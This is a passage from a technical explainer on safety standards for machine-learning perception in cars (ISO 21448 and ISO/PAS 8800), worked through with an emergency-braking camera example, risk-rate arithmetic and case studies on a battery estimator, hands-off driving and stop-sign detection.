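$$R_{HB}=\frac{10^{-8}}{0.05\times0.1\times0.01}=2\times10^{-4}\text{ per hour},$$

or one false braking in 5,000 hours. The permitted rate is 20,000 times the accepted rate of harm, so errors in the three probabilities matter a great deal.

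| Assumption | Permitted rate per hour | Hours per false braking |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 5,000 |
| Any one probability twice as high | $1\times10^{-4}$ | 10,000 |
| All three twice as high | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 40,000 |
| Exposure 0.5 instead of 0.05 | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 50,000 |

The result is equally sensitive to a given percentage error in each factor, but the smallest factor is usually the hardest to estimate. If the 1% comes from 2 severe injuries in 200 collisions, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the permitted rate could be anywhere from about $6\times10^{-5}$ to $1.7\times10^{-3}$ per hour. Betschinske and colleagues note that the formula does not account for this uncertainty.

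Putze and colleagues find three further faults. The probabilities should be conditional on everything earlier in the chain, the formula ignores the fact that several behaviours can cause the same harm, and it treats the factors as independent of the system. Their replacement sums over every combination of triggering condition $T$, hazardous behaviour $B$ and hazardous event $E$ that can lead to the harm $H$:

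$$P(H)\le\sum_{T,B,E}P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(E\mid B,T)\,P(H\mid E,B,T).$$

The difference is large for a camera network. Suppose life-size posters of people cause $10^{-4}$ false brakings per hour and reflections on wet roads cause another $10^{-4}$, which together equal the permitted $2\times10^{-4}$. But the posters are at busy bus stops, where another vehicle is close behind half the time. Severe injuries from the posters then occur at $10^{-4}\times0.5\times0.1\times0.01=5\times10^{-8}$ per hour, and those from reflections at $5\times10^{-9}$. The sum is 5.5 times the accepted rate, although the function meets its target. Retraining could also raise the risk without changing the number of false brakings, by shifting them from quiet streets to busy ones.

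The same division gives a much stricter limit for missed pedestrians. If a miss means failing to detect someone already in the car's path, exposure is 1 by definition. If drivers fail to prevent a collision after 20% of misses, and 30% of those collisions cause severe injury, an accepted rate of $10^{-8}$ permits about $1.7\times10^{-7}$ misses per hour. Without a driver, the limit falls to about $3.3\times10^{-8}$.

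Betschinske and colleagues describe a second method from Annex C, which splits such a rate further into two factors, the frequency of an event and the probability of misbehaviour when it occurs. If a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 1,000 hours, a rate of $1.7\times10^{-7}$ misses per hour corresponds to missing about 1 in 6,000 such pedestrians. If a team establishes each factor with 97.5% confidence, their product holds with at least 95% confidence.

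This method can also make false braking easier to measure. If 1% of wrongly predicted collisions lead to braking, the function is allowed one wrong prediction per 50 hours, and a test fleet can measure that rate much sooner than the rate of false braking itself. However, the 1% has to hold for the current network, and recordings from an older car may give a biased estimate.

### Searching for triggering conditions

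Clause 7 requires a systematic search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Teams use expert knowledge, supported by inductive methods (from a cause to its effects), deductive methods (from an effect back to its causes) and exploratory methods. For the braking camera, a team might find the following.

| Triggering condition | How a team might find it | How a team might treat it |
|---|---|---|
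| Low sun in front of the camera | Inductive: take each known limit of the camera and ask what it does to the network's output | Use a camera with a wider range of brightness, add a radar, or switch off the function |
| A person partly hidden by a parked car or a carried object | Deductive: start with "the car does not brake" and list reasons why the output could omit a person | Require such people in the training data, and add an obstacle detector that need not recognise them |
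| Unusual clothing, such as a long rain cape | Exploratory: search recordings for objects that the radar reports and the network does not | Collect similar images, retrain, and repeat earlier tests |
| A life-size poster of a person | Exploratory: record braking requests on drives where nobody is in the road | Check size, distance and movement over several frames |

STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) is one structured method, in which analysts start with the commands a controller can give and identify when each would be dangerous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) reports its use on a lane-keeping system. For braking, analysts would consider what happens if the command is missing, unnecessary, late or too short, and then which network outputs could cause each problem. For example, braking could end too soon if the network detects a pedestrian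 and then loses her as she walks behind a parked car.

ISO calls a condition a potential triggering condition until a team has shown that it has the suspected effect. Suppose the network misses 6% of pedestrians near a low sun and 1% of the others. Glare may not be the cause, because a low sun also means long shadows and, on weekdays, crowds of commuters. Adding artificial glare to images the network handled correctly is a more direct test, provided that the artificial glare looks realistic to people and affects the network as real glare does.

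### Changing the design

If the risk is too high, clause 8 lists system modifications, functional restrictions, handing authority back to the driver, and measures against misuse. Which of these will work depends on whether the car can detect the triggering condition.

Low sun is the easiest condition to handle because the car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading. Conventional software can then restrict the function and tell the driver. This doesn't work for partial occlusion or unusual clothing, because the car can't tell when it is overlooking someone. To know that a sheet of plywood was partly hiding a woman, for example, it would already have to have detected her. These conditions call for better training data or a second way of detecting obstacles.

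Some network errors are implausible enough for simple rules to catch. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) gives physically impossible pedestrian sizes and shapes as an example. Such a rule would reject a four-metre figure on a billboard, which helps prevent false braking, but it cannot catch a missed pedestrian because there is no detection to check.

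The team updates the specification after each change and repeats the process. A change that reduces one hazard often increases the other. For example, lowering the confidence threshold for reporting pedestrians leads to fewer missed pedestrians but more false braking, so the team has to check both limits after every adjustment.

### Testing known and unknown scenarios

Clause 9 requires a strategy for verification and validation, with a reason for each method chosen. Clause 10 covers known scenarios, for which the team tests the sensing, the decision to brake, the brakes themselves and then the whole car. To test low sun, it might replay recorded images through the network and then drive towards a dummy at sunrise. One successful run is weak evidence, because a network that detects the dummy at 40 km/h may miss it at 42, when the images differ slightly, so the runs need to vary the speed,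 distance, clothing and angle of the sun.

For unknown hazardous scenarios, Clause 11 recommends methods that include exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly but show statistically that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The lower the permitted incident rate, the more incident-free driving they need. Any hazardous scenario found during testing becomes a known one, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, also describes.

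### Release and observation in use

For release (clause 12), the team reviews the results of the earlier steps and argues that it has achieved SOTIF. The decision can have legal weight. Putze and colleagues report that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that a German regulation on autonomous driving accepts compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. They also find that the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy never require the team to quantify a risk, so a purely qualitative argument can comply.

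Clause 13 requires a process for monitoring the function in the field after release, for instance to check whether the estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. False brakings are fairly easy to count because the car can record each one. Missed pedestrians are harder to find because they leave no entry in the network's own log, so the manufacturer needs another signal, such as hard braking by the driver when the network has reported nobody.

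### The annex on machine learning

Annex D.2 of ISO 21448, "Implications for machine learning", takes up about six pages of the draft *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2021). *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists it as the relevant part of ISO 21448 in an overview of AI standards. Like Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800, it is informative.

The binding requirements are in the main clauses, which apply to networks as they do to other software. After the draft, ISO made this more explicit in the published standard by adding a row for "artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to its table of hazard causes. The definitions also let teams bring training data into the process. An insufficiency of specification can lie in requirements that engineers derive from a safety analysis, even if their company does not call these a specification. If the analysis shows that the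 training set needs examples of partly hidden pedestrians and nobody writes this down, the omission arguably counts as an insufficiency of specification.

### Conditions that nobody can describe

The search for triggering conditions in clause 7 assumes that people can name them. A network may detect a pedestrian in one frame, miss her in the next and detect her again in the third, although no one can see a relevant difference between the images. The triggering condition is then a particular combination of pixel values. Engineers cannot enter it in a catalogue, stage it on a test track or exclude it from the ODD.

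The standard's wording does not strictly rule out such conditions. In ISO's own example, a car brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, and the triggering condition is "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification". That description covers a pattern of pixels as well as glare, but an engineer cannot tell from it what to search for. The formula of Putze and colleagues has a related limit, because it assumes that harm arises only from identified combinations. Misses without a known cause would need a separate term, which a team could estimate from the errors that remain after accounting for every named condition.

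Many unexplained misses may do no harm. If the camera delivers 20 images a second, software that tracks pedestrians can bridge a gap of one or two frames. Misses that last long enough to matter are more likely to have a cause that stays in view, such as plywood or a rain cape, which people can usually describe. This is plausible, but a team would have to check it by examining its own network's long misses.

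Hacker and Seewig, whose work the 2025 literature review describes, built an error detector for a traffic-sign network around the network's functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Teams can also try to catch errors without identifying their causes, by measuring the network's uncertainty and rejecting outputs that are too uncertain.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether such a rule still works under a potential triggering condition. They trained four copies of a lidar-based car detector from different random starting points and treated low confidence or disagreement among the copies as uncertainty. They then chose an uncertainty threshold that kept the average share of wrong detections per frame below a limit in one condition, and applied the same threshold in another. The recordings came from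 the public data sets KITTI and nuScenes.

With wrong detections limited to 10%, a threshold chosen in clear weather let through about 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. The usual score for how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so it did not reveal the problem. With a stricter limit of 1%, some thresholds still met the limit after conditions changed, but they did so mainly by discarding real cars, rejecting at least 71% of the correct detections.

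Patel and Jung caution that the rainy scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not explain these figures. The figures also treat each frame as independent, although successive frames show almost the same scene. When they counted whole recordings instead, they could not tell whether any threshold met the 1% limit. Choosing a threshold for that limit takes at least 299 independent recordings for each condition, and testing it takes another 368. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

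The detector found only 40% of the annotated cars in nuScenes, so the error rates are weak evidence about a production system. A better detector would not fix the shortage of recordings. Even rain, which everyone knows to look for, has too few recordings, and rarer conditions will have fewer still.

### The size of the unknown area

The standard is meant to make area 3 small, but no test can measure its size. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds that ISO 21448 provides no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. A team that discovers 50 new triggering conditions in a year cannot tell what fraction of all triggering conditions it has found.

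One answer is that the risk depends on how often vehicles encounter unknown scenarios, rather than how many such scenarios exist. A thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once in $10^{10}$ hours add up to $10^{-7}$ encounters per hour, while a single one that occurs once in a million hours contributes ten times as much. Test vehicles in ordinary driving encounter scenarios at roughly the same rate as customers will, so a long test without hazardous behaviour gives an upper bound on the total risk even if nobody can list its sources. This works only if the test routes resemble real use, and the distances required can be enormous.

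Simulation is cheaper than test driving, but a simulator contains only what its developers put into it. It can combine known elements in new ways, such as a low sun with a child behind a parked van, but it cannot show a pedestrian carrying plywood unless someone has modelled that object. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten approaches to reducing field tests, including simulation and scenario-based testing. They found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all ten and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, which suggests about as much test driving for level 3 systems as for current level 2 systems. That amount is a judgement about what is practicable, because the distances calculated for higher levels are too long for anyone to drive.

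Retraining makes field tests harder to use. In the test that Betschinske and colleagues describe, the system fails if one hazardous event occurs and the plan allowed for none. The team cannot make up for the event by driving further, and if it was serious enough, the team has to modify the system and start a new test. If the modification is retraining, the distance driven with the old network counts only if the team can argue that the new network is no worse in the scenarios the test covered, including those that nobody flagged because the car handled them well.

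## What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning in vehicles

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives much guidance on how to specify a training set or decide whether a network is ready for release. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), fills part of this gap. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard when a technology is changing quickly. It published this one on 13 December 2024 and already lists it as due for revision. No law requires car makers to follow it, according to *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026).

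### What is in scope

ISO/PAS 8800 covers only safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. The AI may perform the function itself, as in the braking camera, or act as a safety mechanism, such as a learned monitor that checks another component.

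In one respect, ISO/PAS 8800 has a wider scope than ISO 21448. It applies to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, but ISO 21448 does not, because the unit needs no awareness of its surroundings.

Several matters are out of scope or get little attention:

- Hazard analysis and risk assessment remain part of the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.
- The development of AI outside the vehicle is excluded. If a roadside camera reports pedestrians to the car, the specification covers the effect on the car but not how engineers should build the camera.
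- There are no specific guidelines for development tools that themselves use AI, such as a network that labels training images.
- Cybersecurity is excluded, although teams may still have to consider adversarial inputs when they write requirements.

"AI safety" also has a narrow meaning here. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), a webinar by two companies that sell tools and consulting, gives the definition as the absence of unreasonable risk due to AI errors caused by faults and functional insufficiencies. The risk is physical injury, so the definition excludes ethics and long-term concerns. The specification has only a few short sections on value alignment, and *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds them incomplete for language models in cars.

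### How the AI system fits into the vehicle

ISO/PAS 8800 treats the model as part of an AI system, which also includes the code that prepares the model's input and processes its output. The AI system is part of an encompassing system, the vehicle function, which in the running example is automatic emergency braking.

The team responsible for the encompassing system gives the AI team the required functionality, the safety requirements, the interfaces and a definition of the input space, which resembles an ODD. The AI team returns the insufficiencies and triggering conditions it has found, evidence that the AI system meets its requirements, and any measures needed at deployment.

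Suppose the braking team allows the network to miss 1 in 6,000 pedestrians who step into the car's path. The AI team finds that the network meets this limit in ordinary daylight but not against a low sun, and that more training does not help. The AI team reports low sun as a triggering condition. The braking team can then change the design of the whole function, either by adding a radar or by switching the function off when the sun is low.

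Skoglund and colleagues list three reasons why an AI system might not meet its requirements: suitable data may be hard to find, the model may not generalise to new conditions, or the evidence may be too weak to support the claim. In the third case, a team may have to add a radar even if the network is good enough, because the test set is too small to show that it is.

This exchange works only for insufficiencies that the AI team knows about. If nobody has tested the network on pedestrians carrying plywood, the braking team receives no report of the problem and has no reason to add an obstacle detector.

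According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have carried out the safety analyses and written the system-level requirements before the AI lifecycle begins. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that this assumption fails for level 3 systems, because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not break the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates for the AI component. Since a qualitative argument can satisfy ISO 21448, a team could follow all three documents without deriving the figure of 1 in 6,000.

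### Three kinds of error and their causes

The specification addresses hazardous behaviour of the vehicle that results from three kinds of error in its AI elements.

| Kind of error | Example in the braking camera | Main basis for the response |
|---|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | The network misses the woman behind the plywood | ISO 21448, extended for AI |
| Systematic error | A programmer swaps two coordinates in the code that feeds the network | ISO 26262, tailored for AI |
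| Random hardware error | Radiation flips a bit in a stored weight | ISO 26262, tailored for AI |

Under older definitions, engineers could count the plywood miss as a systematic failure. ISO/PAS 8800 puts it in a separate class, but the two classes are not fully distinct. In Mickle and Nelson's paraphrase, a functional insufficiency of an AI model is itself a "systematic safety-related error" caused by the data, the design or the requirements. The miss is therefore systematic in that it has a cause in development and will recur, although nobody can find a fault in the code.

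To trace such errors, the specification uses a cause-and-effect chain, which extends the chain in ISO 21448 back into the development process. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, gives the example of a training set without a certain kind of animal:

1. The specification of the data does not call for this animal.
2. The training set therefore contains no examples of it.
3. The animal appears on the road, which is the triggering condition.
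4. The model fails to detect the animal or takes it for something else.
5. The vehicle may collide with it.

The first two steps matter because the remedy depends on the root cause. In the plywood example, the developers may never have asked for images of people carrying large objects, in which case the requirements need to change. They may have asked for such images but collected too few, which is a data problem. Or they may have collected plenty, but the software shrinks each image so much that the woman's visible feet cover only a few pixels. More images would not solve that design problem.

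The missing animal is an easy case because the team can find the gap by searching the labels. For the plywood, the team would probably have to change one thing at a time, retrain and compare. If adding images helped, that would not prove that missing images were the only cause, since a different network might have worked with the original set. If a miss comes and goes between almost identical frames, the team may find no root cause.

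### What it requires and what it only suggests

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld count 49 normative requirements, all in clauses 7 to 15. A team must meet all of them to claim conformity. "Shall" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation. Each of the nine clauses ends with work products, as evidence that the team has done the work.

The requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 state what a team must achieve and let the team choose most of the methods. In clause 9, on safety requirements, the "General requirements" section takes up about one page of fifteen. Most of the rest explains how to derive requirements and what to consider. Even the lifecycle diagram in clause 7 is a reference example that a company can adapt.

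The most specific technical advice is in the eight annexes, which fill about a third of the document and are all informative, meaning that they set no requirements. In ISO's draft of August 2024, Annex G covers redundant architectures, out-of-distribution inputs, training methods that make a model more robust, the calibration of confidence scores, and maps of the image regions that influenced an output. Annex H lists performance metrics. A team conforms by meeting the requirements in the main clauses, whether or not it uses these techniques and metrics.

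Companies seem to be at an early stage of adopting ISO/PAS 8800. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers in their first round, with an average of 21 years' experience. Some knew the specification, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it. Two thirds of the interviewees worked in Sweden, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

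### The stages of the lifecycle

The clauses follow the order of a development project, but developers return to earlier steps whenever they find an unmet requirement or a wrong assumption.

| Clause | What the team produces | For the braking camera |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Management | A lifecycle and safety plan for the project | A plan that says who decides whether a retrained network may go into cars |
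| 8. Assurance argument | A reasoned case that the AI system is safe enough | The case for releasing the pedestrian network |
| 9. Safety requirements | Requirements for the AI system and its limits over the input space | A limit on missed pedestrians, by day and under street lighting |
| 10. Technology and architecture | A choice of AI technology, architecture and development measures | A detection network, with a radar to cover low sun |
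| 11. Data | Data requirements, and data sets that meet them | Images that include partly hidden pedestrians |
| 12. Verification and validation | Test results for the model, the AI system and its use in the vehicle function | Tests on recorded images, then in a car |
| 13. Safety analysis | An analysis of AI errors, their causes and possible measures | An explanation of why the network fails against a low sun |
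| 14. Operation | Arrangements for monitoring, field data and changes | A way to find missed pedestrians in customers' cars |
| 15. Tools | Grounds for confidence in the tools that produced the model | Checks on the training framework |

The requirements in clause 9 must combine numbers with conditions that a team can assess without calculating a probability. Mickle and Nelson give the example of a requirement that two consecutive misses of a nearby pedestrian occur less than $10^{-6}$ times per hour. The input space is too complex to compute that probability directly, so the team refines the requirement into a limit that it can check against a set amount of driving. It also requires the data to include sufficiently diverse pedestrians, because a long drive past similar pedestrians would reveal little about how the network handles others.

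Annex D lists twelve safety-related properties that a team can use to look for missing requirements. They include robustness, reliability, resilience, predictability, explainability, and bias and fairness. The list also includes maintainability but omits availability, which the railway RAMS standards cover. The annex applies maintainability to the organisation and its processes, whereas the railway standards apply it to the item. ISO/PAS 8800 is therefore not a RAMS standard for learned components. A team that follows it may set a limit on missed pedestrians without specifying how much of the time the braking function must be working.

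Under Clause 11, engineers specify, design, build and check a data set much as they would a component. They start with the AI system's safety requirements and analyse which gaps in the data could violate them. From this they write data requirements, each of which must be traceable to an AI safety requirement, and then design and collect the set. They then verify and validate it, and maintain it as the system or its input space changes. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists completeness and independence among the properties to check. For example, a set without rain would be incomplete, and a test set would lack independence if it came from the same drives as the training set. According to the paper, the main difficulty is updating data sets fast enough to keep up with changes in the models.

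Testing and safety analysis depend on each other. Under clause 12, developers test the model and the AI system against their own requirements, then check in the encompassing system whether meeting those requirements makes the function safe. If a test fails, they use the safety analysis in clause 13 to estimate the effect on safety and look for a root cause in the requirements, the data or the model. Skoglund and colleagues mention established techniques for this analysis, such as fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to its causes. If the results lead to new requirements, the developers return to clause 9.

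After release, the team keeps checking whether its safety argument still holds. The team must approve any modified version of the AI system, such as a retrained one, before putting it into cars.

A use case from the British standards body (BSI, 2025) follows the lifecycle for an object detector but does not address every requirement. Two research papers also apply parts of the specification, one to a battery and the other to a driving function.

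### Case study: a battery's state of charge

Skoglund and colleagues studied a learned battery estimator that calculates the state of charge from voltage, current and temperature. They concluded that ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 were sufficient, because ISO 21448 is meant for systems with complex sensors and the estimator has no camera or radar. This conclusion fits ISO's example of the engine control unit. The estimator can still have functional insufficiencies, such as poor estimates for a battery much colder than those in the training data, but ISO/PAS 8800 covers these by itself.

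Skoglund and colleagues used the simple monitor around the estimator as a boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. They went through ISO 26262's table of sensor failures and the measures against them, and assigned each measure to the monitor or the estimator. The monitor's measures fall under ordinary functional safety, while the estimator's need evidence from the AI lifecycle.

The experiment tested how faulty inputs affect the estimator's predictions. The estimator was an existing recurrent network, a type suited to sequences, and made each prediction from 300 successive readings. The researchers scaled all inputs to between 0 and 1 and stored them as 64-bit numbers. In each run, they held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for an entire discharge and compared the predictions with those from clean data.

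Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. The effect also depended on the charge level. For example, one exponent bit of the voltage, when stuck at 1, mattered only below about 44% charge, where it turns a scaled reading of 0.4 into 1.6. Above that level, the scaled voltage is over 0.5 and the bit is already 1.

A range check would catch 1.6, because the inputs should never exceed 1. Faults in the other direction are harder to catch. If one of the highest exponent bits sticks at 0, a reading of 0.8 becomes almost zero, which is within range. These faults caused significant errors in the predictions. Temperature readings changed the most when bits stuck at 0 but affected the predictions the least, so engineers cannot judge the danger of a fault from the change in the input alone.

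The study's link to the actual hazard, overcharging, is weak in three places. Estimates that are too low can lead to overcharging, but the study reports absolute and squared deviations, which do not show whether an estimate was too low or too high. The estimator was trained on six discharge cycles, but overcharging happens during charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe the results are illustrative for charging too, but did not test this. They also left evaluating the monitor to future work. The monitor and the estimator both rely on voltage, so a single faulty voltage sensor might cause errors in both.

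The experiment is therefore more relevant to sensor faults, which ISO 26262 already addressed, than to the output insufficiencies that ISO/PAS 8800 was written for. A test with cold or aged batteries and intact sensors would have been closer to what ISO/PAS 8800 adds.

### Case study: hands-off driving

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies all three documents to a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In its hazard scenario, the car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, but the perception software places it on the motorway and offers the function. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

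Under ISO 26262, they rated the event as S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), E2 (low exposure) and C2 (normally controllable). This combination falls below ASIL A and is rated QM (quality management), so the hazard places no ASIL requirements on the component. Under ISO 21448, they gave the same severity and controllability ratings, which were enough to require further assessment, so a company that looked only at the ASIL would have stopped too early.

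Abbaspour and colleagues explain the QM rating by the driver's responsibility for activating the function in the right place. Exposure also affects the rating, since with the same severity and controllability, medium exposure would give ASIL A and high exposure ASIL B. ISO 21448 omits exposure at this step, so it will include hazards that ISO 26262 rates as QM. The case shows that a QM component can need a SOTIF analysis, but not that its risk is high. To derive requirements for the AI, Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion.

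It starts with a SOTIF requirement to use diverse sensing to keep the function within its ODD. It then turns this, step by step, into nine requirements for the perception software, including the following.

| Source of the requirement | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy when GPS is off by 5 metres, with moderate camera noise or bad weather |
| Reliability | Classify at least 99% of cases correctly, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
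| Bias and fairness | Keep differences in accuracy between regions and road conditions within 2% |
| Safety analysis | Calculate a confidence score at least five times a second; if it falls below 0.80, alert the driver and slow down |
| Functional insufficiencies | If the estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less |
| Measures outside the vehicle | Synchronise the map with a server at least every 24 hours |

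Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept, and its thresholds are illustrative. It is still a useful test of the method because it shows how a vague requirement can become one that a tester can measure, and how easily the resulting requirements can conflict. This set is not consistent, so it falls short of the aim of clause 9, which Mickle and Nelson describe as a "complete and consistent" set of requirements.

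If the software classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the same requirement allows only one. Both limits could make sense if the second counted whole episodes instead of single classifications, but the requirement does not define it that way. The response to position drift is a more serious problem, because a car that slows to 10 km/h on a motorway when its map position has drifted by 3 metres creates a new hazard for the traffic behind it. That hazard would have to go back to the vehicle-level analysis through the exchange with the encompassing system.

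The paper proposes to test the requirements against a target such as $10^{-6}$ undesired events per kilometre, and to tighten them if the measured risk is too high. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is $10^{-3}$ per kilometre, so to meet the target, no more than 1 in 1,000 false classifications could lead to an undesired event. That fraction depends on how often a motorway runs beside a similar road and how quickly drivers notice the mistake, and the paper estimates neither. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, the paper's example of tightening, should reduce false activations, but it would also make the function unavailable more often on real motorways.

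## From a vehicle safety requirement to requirements on a model and its data

The thresholds in the hands-off driving study were illustrative. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), an example written for BSI, Richard Hawkins of the University of York begins one step earlier, with the number of errors a vehicle may make. He turns a limit on missed stop signs into requirements for a network and its training images, and ends with a test in synthetic haze. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a journal paper by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), describes the same example and words one of the requirements more clearly.

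The network receives frames from a video camera, draws a box around each road sign and classifies the sign. Other software combines the detections into a list of nearby objects, which a decision component uses to control the car.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Miss no more than a permitted number of stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Component | Detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres |
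| Component | Detect a stop sign that does not exist in less than 1% of frames |
| Component | Place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Model | Keep that score across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage |
| Data | Meet five requirements on the camera, the signs, the boxes, the number of examples and the conditions shown |

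The derivation is valid only if a model that meets the requirements in the lower rows also meets those in the higher rows. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* notes that the relationship between system-level requirements and detailed machine-learning requirements is not always obvious.

### From missed signs to missed frames

Hawkins gives no figure for the permitted misses. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving one from the performance of a careful and competent human driver. Suppose the limit is one missed stop sign in 100,000 miles and the car meets 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles. It then meets 10,000 signs in 100,000 miles, so it may miss 1 in 10,000.

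The car has many chances to see each sign. At 30 mph it covers 80 metres in six seconds, during which a camera running at 20 frames a second takes about 120 pictures. The example does not state the speed and braking assumptions behind the 80 metres. Braking at 3 m/s², even a car that reacts instantly can stop within 80 metres only from 49 mph or less, and from 60 mph it needs 120 metres.

The 95% rule limits only the average miss rate. Let $p$ be the probability that the network misses a particular sign in any one frame. It varies from sign to sign, because one sign is clean and another has a branch across it. If misses of the same sign are otherwise independent, the probability of missing a randomly chosen sign in all of $n$ frames is

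$$P(\text{all } n \text{ frames missed})=E[p^n],$$

where $E$ is the average over signs. The rule requires only that $E[p]$ is at most 0.05. If the car has ten frames in which to notice a sign, four detectors that all meet the rule give very different results.

| How the 5% of missed frames arises | Signs missed in all ten frames | Missed signs per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Every sign has a miss rate of 5% | about $10^{-13}$ | $10^{-11}$ |
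| 90% of signs have a miss rate of 1%, and 10% have 41% | 0.0013% | 0.0013 |
| 95% of signs have a miss rate of 1%, and 5% have 81% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 95% of signs are never missed, and 5% always are | 5% | 5 |

The limit is 0.01 missed signs per 1,000 miles. The detector with purely random errors misses a billion times fewer signs than the limit allows, and the one that overlooks one sign in twenty misses 500 times as many as it allows. Real detectors are likely to fall between these extremes, because successive frames show the same sign with the same branch across it, so errors in those frames are correlated.

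Counting frames also gives slow traffic too much weight. Suppose the network misses one sign in all 120 frames of an approach, then detects another in every frame of a two-minute queue. The queue adds 2,400 correct frames, so the network has missed a sign in only 4.8% of frames and still meets the rule.

*The missing link* (2021) proposes a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors in terms of the errors in individual frames. The safety case needs this expression because hazards depend on sequences of errors, but a detector works on single frames. The expression can differ between conditions. For the stop sign, engineers might justify treating errors in successive frames as nearly independent when camera noise causes them, but not when a branch obscures the sign.

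In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. Safety in that design depends on how often the detector misses 14 frames in a row, which could be too often even if it gets 99% of frames right.

The length of gaps in detection also mattered in a simulation reported in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020). A simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light, while the researchers hid that vehicle from the car's perception for random intervals. More frequent detection reduced collisions only until the car detected the vehicle in about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect.

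Short gaps can also be dangerous. In the same study, the tracker repeatedly lost track of a pedestrian crossing the road, so the car could not estimate his speed and did not brake. A stop sign does not move, so long gaps in detecting it are probably more dangerous than short ones. A requirement on the whole approach to a sign, such as that no more than 1 in 10,000 signs go undetected until it is too late to stop, would limit long gaps directly.

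### Two readings of the false-detection requirement

To limit false braking, Hawkins requires that where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the probability of no detection must exceed 99%, which allows false detections in less than 1% of frames. It could also mean only that the probability of a false detection must not exceed 99%, which would let the component report a nonexistent sign in up to 99% of frames.

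An hour of driving without stop signs produces 72,000 frames at 20 frames a second. The strict reading allows up to about 720 false detections, and the loose one up to about 71,000. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by specifying that the probability of a false detection must be less than 1% in each frame.

Even 720 false detections an hour would be far too many if the car braked for each one. The decision component could wait for five detections in a row before braking, which would remove almost all independent errors, since $0.01^5$ is $10^{-10}$. But the car would still brake for a red advertisement that the network mistakes for a stop sign in every frame. As with missed signs, the rate per frame is not enough to predict how the car will behave.

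### What mean average precision measures

The example replaces the three component requirements with one score. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, set out the usual definitions. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the detected box $D$ with the true box $G$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|D\cap G|}{|D\cup G|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a detected box has the right size but is a third of its width too far to the left, its IoU is 0.5. Testers commonly count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5 or 0.7.

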